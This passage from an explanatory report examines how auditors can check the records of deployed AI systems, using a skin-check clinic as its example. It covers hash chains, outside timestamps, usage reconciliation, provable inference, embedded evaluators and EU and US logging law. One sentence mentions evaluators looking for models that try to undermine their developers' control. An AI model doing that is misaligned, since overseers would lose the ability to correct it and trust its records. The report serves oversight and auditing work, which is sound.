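4. If a nurse approves one, the software records the approval and blocks the message, so that no patient receives it.

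Suppose the nurses catch 120 of the 200. The detection rate is 60 per cent, and the usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval of

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200) = 0.60 ± 0.07

or about 53 to 67 per cent. This puts the clinic near the middle row of the table. If the nurses correct 200 real drafts a year and catch 60 per cent of the faulty ones, about 333 drafts are faulty and 133 of them reach patients. Across the whole interval, the number that reach patients runs from about 100 to 175. The clinic now has an estimate of harm that it couldn't have got from any number of approval records.

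The estimate assumes the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the true detection rate is lower and more bad advice is getting through. Litvak acknowledges not knowing how closely the errors planted in the psychology papers resemble real ones. The clinic can reduce this problem by planting copies of errors its assistant has actually made, including omissions. It can also have a dermatologist re-examine a sample of real cases without time pressure and compare the findings with what the nurses caught.

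The managers also need to count how often nurses reject sound drafts, because a nurse who rejected everything would catch all 200 errors. They should be cautious about ranking individual nurses. A nurse who caught 12 of 20 planted errors also scored 60 per cent, but the interval for that nurse runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. If a few nurses handled most of the planted drafts, the interval for the whole clinic should be wider too, because the 200 results wouldn't be independent.

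Nurses should know that such tests take place, but not which drafts are included. They may then read more carefully, which is good for patients. But testing only during one announced week would make the clinic's reviews look better than they are for the rest of the year.

For the patient's complaint, the six seconds and the unplayed recording are much stronger evidence than any detection rate.

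## How can an auditor tell that the record is complete and unaltered?

The six-second figure comes from the clinic's own computers. When the complaint arrived in April, an administrator could have changed the length of the nurse's review in the database from 6 seconds to 60, and an auditor who looked later would have found an ordinary entry.

A record can mislead even if nobody has edited it. The software may never have recorded an event, such as a second message that a nurse sent from another screen. An entry may also have been false when the software wrote it, such as a transcript with "hasn't bled" where the patient said "has". These faults need separate checks. A hash chain, the usual protection against editing, detects neither.

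### How a hash chain works

A single hash can show whether one file has changed. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the entries before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint, and H is a hashing method such as SHA-256. The software joins the previous fingerprint to the new entry and hashes the result. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so the software uses a fixed value instead.

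SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, but a toy version follows the same steps. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 0, and the entries below are the lengths of three reviews in seconds.

| Entry | Review time | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 7 × 0 + 41 = 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 × 41 + 6 = 293 | 93 |
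| 3 | 25 | 7 × 93 + 25 = 676 | 76 |

If someone changes the second entry to 60, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 41 + 60 = 347, which gives a fingerprint of 47 instead of the recorded 93. If that person also replaces 93 with 47, the second entry passes but the third fails, because 7 × 47 + 25 = 354 gives 54 instead of the recorded 76.

Unlike SHA-256, the toy version is easy to cheat, since changing 6 to 106 leaves every fingerprint as it was.

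A failed check shows where the stored record becomes inconsistent, but not who changed it or what the entry used to say, so the auditor still needs a backup copy.

### Why the chain needs an outsider

The editor can then replace 76 with 54, which makes the whole chain consistent again. The hashing method is public, so anyone who can write to the entire log can do this. The clinic's chain would have about 110,000 entries a year, and a laptop could recalculate all of them in seconds.

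Deleting entries from the end of the chain is even easier. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still pass the check. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but that claim is too strong when only the operator holds the chain. Their checking program reports how many entries it checked, which helps only if the auditor knows how many there should be.

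The clinic can fix this by giving its latest fingerprint to someone it doesn't control. Every midnight, its software could send the day's last fingerprint to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the date and returns a receipt. The fingerprint contains no readable patient information. If the service received 76 on the night of 3 March and the clinic later produces a chain that gives 54 for that night, the auditor knows the chain has changed. To get a false review time past this check, the clinic would have had to make the edit before that midnight, weeks before anyone complained.

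A clinic might keep two versions of the chain, submit fingerprints from both, and later produce whichever version suited it. A service that publishes every fingerprint it receives under the clinic's name would expose this.

The receipts also help date the entries. If the clinic adds each receipt to the chain, any entry between two receipts must have been added after the first and before the second. An auditor can then detect a computer clock that was wrong by more than a day.

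### A working design, largely untested

Ojewale and colleagues published a small open-source version of such a trail in January 2026. Code attached to ordinary AI software writes an entry when, for example, someone registers a dataset, a training run ends or a live request arrives. Managers use a separate command to add approvals, exceptions and formal statements, each with an owner and a reason. Each entry is a line in a single file and has a time, identifiers for the model and the deployment, the previous line's fingerprint and its own. A checking function recalculates the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

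For live requests, the software stores hashes of the request and the response, and optionally a short preview. The clinic could therefore delete a patient's recording without breaking the chain if the chain contained only the recording's hash.

The demonstration shows that the parts fit into common software with little extra code. The paper describes the overhead as modest but reports no measurements. The researchers didn't run the system in a working organisation, ask auditors to investigate a case with it, or have anyone try to defeat it. The design includes signatures and outside timestamps as options, but the demonstration has only the chain, which its operator could rebuild. The paper recommends field experiments on whether an audit trail changes how people behave.

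The design also offers storage that blocks edits for a set period, or a ledger in which a neutral party collects entries from several organisations. For the clinic, sending a nightly fingerprint to an outsider is probably the cheapest protection, and it works with whatever database the clinic already has.

### Finding what nobody logged

If a fourth nurse had reviewed a draft and the software had not recorded the review, the three fingerprints in the toy chain would still be 41, 93 and 76, so no check on the chain could reveal the omission. The auditor has to find some other trace of the review, preferably one that somebody else keeps.

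An auditor can start by checking the record against the provider's bills. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request and report them to the customer. The clinic can't edit the provider's usage records, and the provider has little reason to leave out a call it could charge for.

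In a hypothetical reconciliation for March, the storage service counts uploads, the model's provider counts the calls it bills to the software company, and a phone-notification service counts the messages it delivers.

| Event | Outside count | Clinic's log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads received | 850 | 838 | 12 |
| Model calls | 859 | 847 | 12 |
| Messages delivered | 845 | 833 | 12 |

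The log has nine more model calls than uploads because the software repeated nine calls that timed out. It has five fewer messages than uploads because nurses rejected five drafts. Once both differences are accounted for, every row has the same gap of 12. Most likely, 12 patients sent photos, the model drafted advice, and the patients received it, all without an entry in the log. An old version of the app that sends requests by an unlogged route could cause this.

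Other patterns would suggest other faults. If the uploads row had a gap of 12 and the other two rows matched, the 12 photos probably never reached the model. If only the model calls had a gap, someone might be running tests on the clinic's account or misusing it.

Equal totals don't prove that nothing is missing, because 12 lost entries and 12 duplicates would cancel out. The auditor should match individual request numbers where the outside services keep them, which would also identify the 12 patients. The outside counts must also be independent of the log. If the software company produced both the log and a usage report from the same database, an event missing from one would be missing from the other, so the clinic should ask for the provider's own figures. Even those figures have limits when the provider may be dishonest. Ansari considers twelve combinations of an adversary's role and ability.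 Usage counts apply to six of them, and Ansari rates the counts adequate against three and inadequate against two.

Auditors also need independent evidence to detect entries that were false when the software wrote them. A hash chain would show that the transcript has read "hasn't bled" since 3 March, but only the recording could show that the transcript was wrong.

### Proving which model ran

The clinic's record gives the model's name as "skin-assistant-2026-02-10", but that name comes from whoever supplied the answer. A reseller could send requests to a cheaper model and return the expensive model's name. Chaining and timestamping the entry would not reveal that the name is false.

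A provider could offer better evidence in several ways, which Ansari rates by how close they are to use.

| Method | How it works | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware | The model runs in an isolated part of a chip, which signs a statement of the code it loaded | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years |
| Certificate for each output | Trusted hardware signs a certificate that belongs to one answer | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years |
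| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider attaches a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answer, without revealing the weights | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years |

Sealed hardware is the closest to practical use because companies already sell it, but none of the four providers offered it as part of its ordinary model service when Ansari collected their documentation in May 2026. The ratings of the twenty mechanisms are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second person rated seven of them and gave the same rating on five. Ansari finds none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself and wants to deceive the inspector.

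Zero-knowledge proofs have moved quickly since then. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, the company and its collaborators introduced a prototype called FlashProve. It works in three steps:

1. The provider computes a fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment, and publishes it. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
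2. For each request, the provider generates a proof of about 19 megabytes.
3. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof can check that they belong together. This takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor running 24 threads, or 21 on one.

The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters. On a single high-end GPU, it handled about 110 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens would take around nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

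The clinic couldn't use FlashProve yet. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, and a single photo may need more. It also requires a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The team proved the protocol's security properties in the proof-checking language Lean, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

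FlashProve only covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the top-scoring token. Ordinary services round numbers differently and usually pick tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the provable version's top choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the provable version from the start. Otherwise, an honest answer could fail the check, and the failure would not show whether someone had swapped the model.

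FlashProve suggests that Ansari's estimate of five to ten years may be too long for short text requests, though a 70-fold overhead will keep such proofs out of most products for now. If that overhead falls enough, a proof stored with each entry would also reveal edits to the draft, because a changed draft would no longer match its proof. The clinic could still delete an entry and its proof together, and the auditor would again have to compare counts to detect the deletion.

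### When the company under review holds the records

The big AI companies hold nearly all the evidence about how they train and monitor their models, so outsiders have mostly worked from what a company gave them. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the unpublished evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. A reviewer can look for contradictions in such material but can't easily tell what the company left out.

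Anthropic's new terms go further. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

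OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, each with a limited assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the publication terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

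The main benefit of access to internal systems and employees is that an auditor can look for records that nobody offered. With access to several systems, the auditor can do the kind of reconciliation described above, for instance by comparing the list of training runs with the list of runs that the monitoring software covered. Employees are just as useful, because they may know about events that were never logged.

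OpenAI's terms are weakest on this second point. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

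Even a complete record is of limited use if auditors don't have time to read it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an inquiry into a security incident at OpenAI in July, for which three outside researchers had six days on site. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details.

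Redaction is less damaging than a missing log entry if the assessor can say where it happened and whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer depend entirely on the companies' word. METR would be easier to trust if the companies didn't choose their own assessors.

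These arrangements cover models and safeguards, and they wouldn't help with a dispute over one answer. Anthropic's terms don't allow access to customer data, so even if "skin-assistant" ran on a Claude model, METR's staff couldn't look up request 58213. The clinic would need a right to that check in its contract with the software company, and the software company would need the same right from the model's provider.

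## What does the law require to be kept, and what does keeping it cost?

The clinic can negotiate for evidence in its contracts, but the law sets the minimum it must keep. In the EU, the main logging rules are in the AI Act and apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as scoring credit applications, filtering CVs, pricing insurance or triaging emergency calls (Help Net Security, *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, 2026). It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs outside approval under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. If the clinic were in the EU, its assistant would probably fall into the second group, because software that helps to assess a disease usually counts as a medical device.

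These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities' slowness in setting up the bodies that check compliance. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of the logging articles.

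The rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A lender could buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet any of these duties. An auditor should therefore find out when a system went on the market before assuming that a log exists.

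### The EU's general rule

The core duty, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The record has to serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially changed it;
- helping the provider to monitor the system after selling it;
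- helping the deployer to monitor it in use.

AESIA (2025), a record-keeping guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, quotes two further articles that deal with retention. The provider and the deployer must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change that period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

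The general rule doesn't mention prompts, responses, photos or recordings. The clinic's six-line log might well fail to meet it, because the log wouldn't show that an upload had failed, and an assistant that gives advice about a photo it never received endangers health. But adding an "upload failed" entry would probably be enough to meet the rule, and the clinic could still delete every photo and recording. The log might then comply with the Act without showing an auditor whether the patient said the mole had bled.

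These duties also don't apply to the company that supplies the underlying model. A general-purpose model doesn't become high-risk when someone builds a high-risk product on it, as Help Net Security explains, so the duties fall on the software company and the clinic. But the amended Act requires the software company and its model supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The software company could use that agreement to find out exactly which model version produced each answer.

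The general rule on logs may be weakened for medical devices. The European Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. These include the software company's duties as provider to build a system that can log and to keep the logs, but not the clinic's duty as deployer to keep whatever logs it controls.

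### The one system with a list

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. For example, a football stadium might use cameras to check arriving fans against a list of people it has banned.

| The log must cover | Invented entry | What an auditor can check |
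|---|---|---|
| Period of each use | 14 March, 13:00 to 15:10 | Whether the stadium used the system only when it was allowed to |
| Reference database | Banned list as of 12 March | Whether the person belonged on the list |
| Input that produced a match | Camera image of the face | Whether it is the same person |
| People who verified the match | Two named stewards | Whom to ask, and what training they had |

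The fourth row follows from another rule in the Act, that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

A prompt-response log has no equivalent of the second or fourth row, and it often lacks the third. But this list has gaps too. The stadium must record who checked the match but not what they saw or how long they took, so the entry could be as uninformative as the clinic's "Approved". It also has to keep the input only when there was a match. If 20,000 fans arrive and the system reports 15 matches, an auditor can count the false matches among those 15 but not the banned fans the system missed, because the stadium doesn't have to keep the other 19,985 images. That is probably the right choice, since nearly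 all of those images would show people who had done nothing wrong.

Article 12 sets only general aims for other systems, probably because they vary so much, though it doesn't give a reason. It covers both insulin pumps and credit scoring, and a requirement to log the "reference database" would make no sense for an insulin pump. Biometric identification works in much the same way wherever people use it, so lawmakers could list the specific evidence to keep. For everything else, they required traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and left the details to technical standards, as EU product law usually does.

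### What the draft standards add

Two standards are meant to supply those details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers the technical side of logging, and the European standard EN 18229-1 builds on it and ties it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had just gone out for comment. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the catalogue entry for the European draft, gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the standards bodies have decided to save time by letting an AI standard skip its formal vote if the comment stage goes well. They then leave any comments for the next version.

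The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and, if it reflects the law accurately, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does a company that follows the standard get a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If publication happens on schedule, the Commission will have about six months for the review and listing before the first deadline.

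The international draft is strongest on failures. It would have systems log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, according to a summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE. When a step fails, the log should include the failed operation, any retries, the fallback used and whether the system told the user. A clinic that followed the draft would have a record of its failed uploads. The draft doesn't require a fixed format, though it includes a sample data structure.

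The European draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur. In the clinic's case, a photo that never arrives is therefore an event, and the log can cover it even if no program reported an error.

It also ties retention to the kind of harm. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. A missed melanoma can take longer than six months to come to light, so a clinic that deleted its logs after the legal minimum would probably not meet this standard.

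The third detail is less helpful to patients. For the purposes of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Both checks are about the product, so "Skin-assistant" could have passed them on 3 March and still given this patient bad advice because of one wrong word in a transcript. The draft may change before publication, but under its current definition a compliant log may not settle an individual complaint.

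### Spain's guide

AESIA's guidance is more concrete than either draft, though it isn't binding and dates from December 2025, before the amendments. It lists 19 kinds of information that records often contain, including the model's version and settings, the input data and its source, the output, any alerts, and the identity of the user or system that logged the event.

The guide lets companies choose which of the 19 to record. It tells them to start from their list of risks and decide, for each measure that is supposed to control a risk, whether they need evidence that the measure worked. In its examples, the record for a system that recommends staff for promotion includes each candidate's profile, the assessors' comments and the justification for the decision, while the record for an automatic insulin system includes the dose and the patient's blood glucose before and after.

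Few logs record what happened to the patient afterwards, as the glucose reading does. If the clinic stored each mole's later diagnosis with the original advice, it could learn how often the advice was wrong without waiting for complaints. The guide is less useful on review, because it recommends recording who took each action but doesn't list what that person had on the screen.

### How US finance compares

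US financial rules require firms to keep more than prompts and outputs, but most of these requirements come from laws that predate generative AI and don't mention it. FINRA's suggestions for brokerage firms address generative AI, but they are voluntary and don't cover the original documents or the intermediate steps.

The legal requirements depend on a record's purpose, regardless of the technology that produced it. Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep the business communications they send and receive, generally for three years. If an employee edits an email that an AI assistant drafted to a client, the firm must keep the version the client received. That part of the rule doesn't require the firm to keep the passage the assistant retrieved while drafting.

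Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on discrimination in lending, requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and any other written or recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. Suppose a bank's AI system extracts the figure "$4,150 a month" from a scanned payslip. The bank used the payslip to evaluate the application, so keeping only a log of the extracted figure would probably not satisfy the rule.

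For credit decisions, this old rule preserves the information behind a decision better than the EU's new rule does, and it requires records to be kept four times as long. It is weaker on records of the system itself. It doesn't expressly require the model's version or a record of errors, while the EU rule's general purposes probably require both. An auditor who has the payslip but not the model version can show that the bank got the income wrong, but may not be able to find out why.

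### The case against keeping everything

European data-protection law would probably forbid the clinic from keeping all of this evidence for ever. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, and it gives health data extra protection. Under its amended text, the AI Act doesn't affect the GDPR, so the six-month minimum for logs doesn't justify keeping every patient's voice for ten years. But the GDPR lets organisations refuse a request for deletion when they need the data for a legal claim, so the clinic could keep a recording relevant to a complaint.

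Original files also contain information that no one intended to collect. A nine-second recording may include a relative talking in the background, and a phone photo may store where it was taken.

A thief can steal anything the clinic keeps. In 2020, an extortionist who had obtained therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from the patients. Once therapy notes are public, the patient can't make them private again, and the same would be true of photos of a patient's body. Vastaamo had to take some of this risk, because therapists need notes to treat patients. But the clinic's nurses don't need a two-year-old recording, and the only reason to keep one is that an auditor might ask for it.

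Finally, courts can demand any records a company has. Axon designed Draft One so that drafts disappeared because it wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches". This objection to keeping records deserves the least sympathy, because the records that embarrass a company are often the ones the other side has a fair claim to see. Deleting records also protects companies less than they may hope. Once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, US federal courts expect the parties to stop deleting relevant data, and they can penalise a party that doesn't take reasonable steps to preserve it. But disclosure can also expose people who have nothing to do with the dispute, as OpenAI's users discovered.

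### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

*The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. They needed users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it, so the publishers argued that evidence was disappearing.

In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to people who had no part in the case, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, let it stand in June. The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise customers or to developers whose contracts provided for no retention.

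The general duty lasted about four and a half months. In October, Wang approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to retain what it had already set aside and keep preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The two sides then argued over which conversations OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI had proposed a random sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed, but later wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. One reason was that conversations without copied text could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

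Statistics supports the same conclusion. If OpenAI had handed over only 500 conversations that contained copied text, nobody could have calculated how common copying was, because calculating a rate also requires the conversations without copying.

Two narrower measures, a random sample and a hold on particular accounts, thus replaced the most intrusive one, which was to save everyone's deleted chats. A company that already kept a well-chosen sample would have a stronger argument against a blanket order, though a court might still want more.

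In the EU, the amended Act similarly lets the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power applies mainly to systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and to those in the largest online platforms and search engines. It would not cover the clinic's assistant if the software company rents its model from someone else.

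### What storage costs

Storage is the easiest objection to test. Take a service that handles 10,000 cases a day, far busier than the clinic, and keeps 3 megabytes (MB) for each one, enough for a photo and a short recording. Over six months, or 183 days, it needs

10,000 × 3 MB × 183 = 5,490,000 MB, or about 5.5 terabytes (TB)

A text log with 10 kilobytes per case needs

10,000 × 10 KB × 183 = 18,300,000 KB, or about 18 gigabytes (GB)

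The full record is 300 times as large as the text log but still costs little to store. If storage costs 2 US cents per gigabyte a month, the full record's 5.5 TB costs about $110 a month and the text log costs 37 cents. Backups might double both figures. For the clinic, with 10,000 cases a year, six months of photos and recordings would take up about 15 GB and cost 30 cents a month.

Video needs much more storage. At 100 MB per case, the same busy service would accumulate 183 TB in six months and pay about $3,700 a month to store it. Cryptographic proofs would also be large, since one 19 MB proof from FlashProve is more than six times the size of the case it would accompany.

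If a company says it keeps few records of photos, speech and scanned documents because storage is expensive, that is probably not the real reason. It spends more on the staff time needed to answer patients who ask for their data, secure the files, and search them for legal requests. Those costs depend more on how sensitive the material is than on how much space it takes up.

### Four ways to keep less

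Organisations can reduce the risks without going back to a six-line log, but each method involves a different trade-off. The figures below are for the service with 10,000 cases a day.

| Method | Files stored | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delete files after 60 days, except in disputed cases | 1.8 TB, plus the disputed cases | Disputes that begin after day 60 |
| Keep a random 1 per cent for six months | 55 GB | The files for 99 in 100 disputed cases |
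| Keep everything for six months but restrict access | 5.5 TB | Speed, and faults that nobody reported |
| Keep redacted copies for six months | Up to 5.5 TB | Whatever the redaction removed |

**Short retention with a hold** suits individual complaints. If one case in 1,000 leads to a dispute, the held files amount to only 30 MB a day. But the length of the ordinary retention period matters. A 30-day limit might have erased the patient's recording before the complaint in April, whereas a 60-day limit would have kept it until 2 May. The hold also has to cover the copies at the software company and its model supplier, and it has to start automatically, because a clinic that decides which complaints deserve a hold can let awkward files expire. The held files can't be used to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong, because they cover only disputed cases.

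**Random samples** are good for estimating how often errors occur but poor for investigating individual complaints. A 1 per cent sample gives the service 18,300 complete cases in six months. If specialists examined 1,000 of them and found 20 with harmful advice, the estimated rate would be 2 per cent, give or take 0.9 points. But a patient with a complaint would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding the recording in the sample. Samples also miss most rare, serious errors. An error that occurs once in 10,000 cases would happen 183 times in six months, and the sample would contain about two of them. The software should choose the sample as cases arrive, before anyone knows which ones will cause problems.

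**Restricted access.** The service could encrypt the files, require two people to approve each opening, and record who looked at what. This protects patients from curious staff and preserves the evidence for any dispute within the period. It does not limit what a court can order, and a thief who obtains the keys can read all the files. Restrictions can also slow the discovery of faults that nobody reported, as Anthropic's privacy rules did in 2025. According to VDE's summary, the international draft standard similarly lets outsiders see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

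**Redaction.** Removing names, faces and background voices reduces the harm from a leak, but it can also remove evidence. If software crops a photo to the mole, it may cut out a tattoo that would have shown the auditor that the leg was another patient's. A replay with the cropped photo would test a different input, and the cropped file wouldn't match the hash of the original. Redaction by hand is expensive, because at one minute per case, 10,000 cases a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working full time. Software is faster but will miss some names and delete some harmless words, so the service would have to check a sample of the redacted records against the originals before deleting the originals.

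A hold and a random sample make up for each other's weaknesses, and the files kept under the 60-day limit and the 1 per cent sample would together take up less than 2 TB. But neither would help a patient who learns of a missed melanoma a year later if their case wasn't in the sample. For uses where the harm is grave and slow to appear, the service would have to keep the original files for longer and accept the extra risk to everyone else's privacy.
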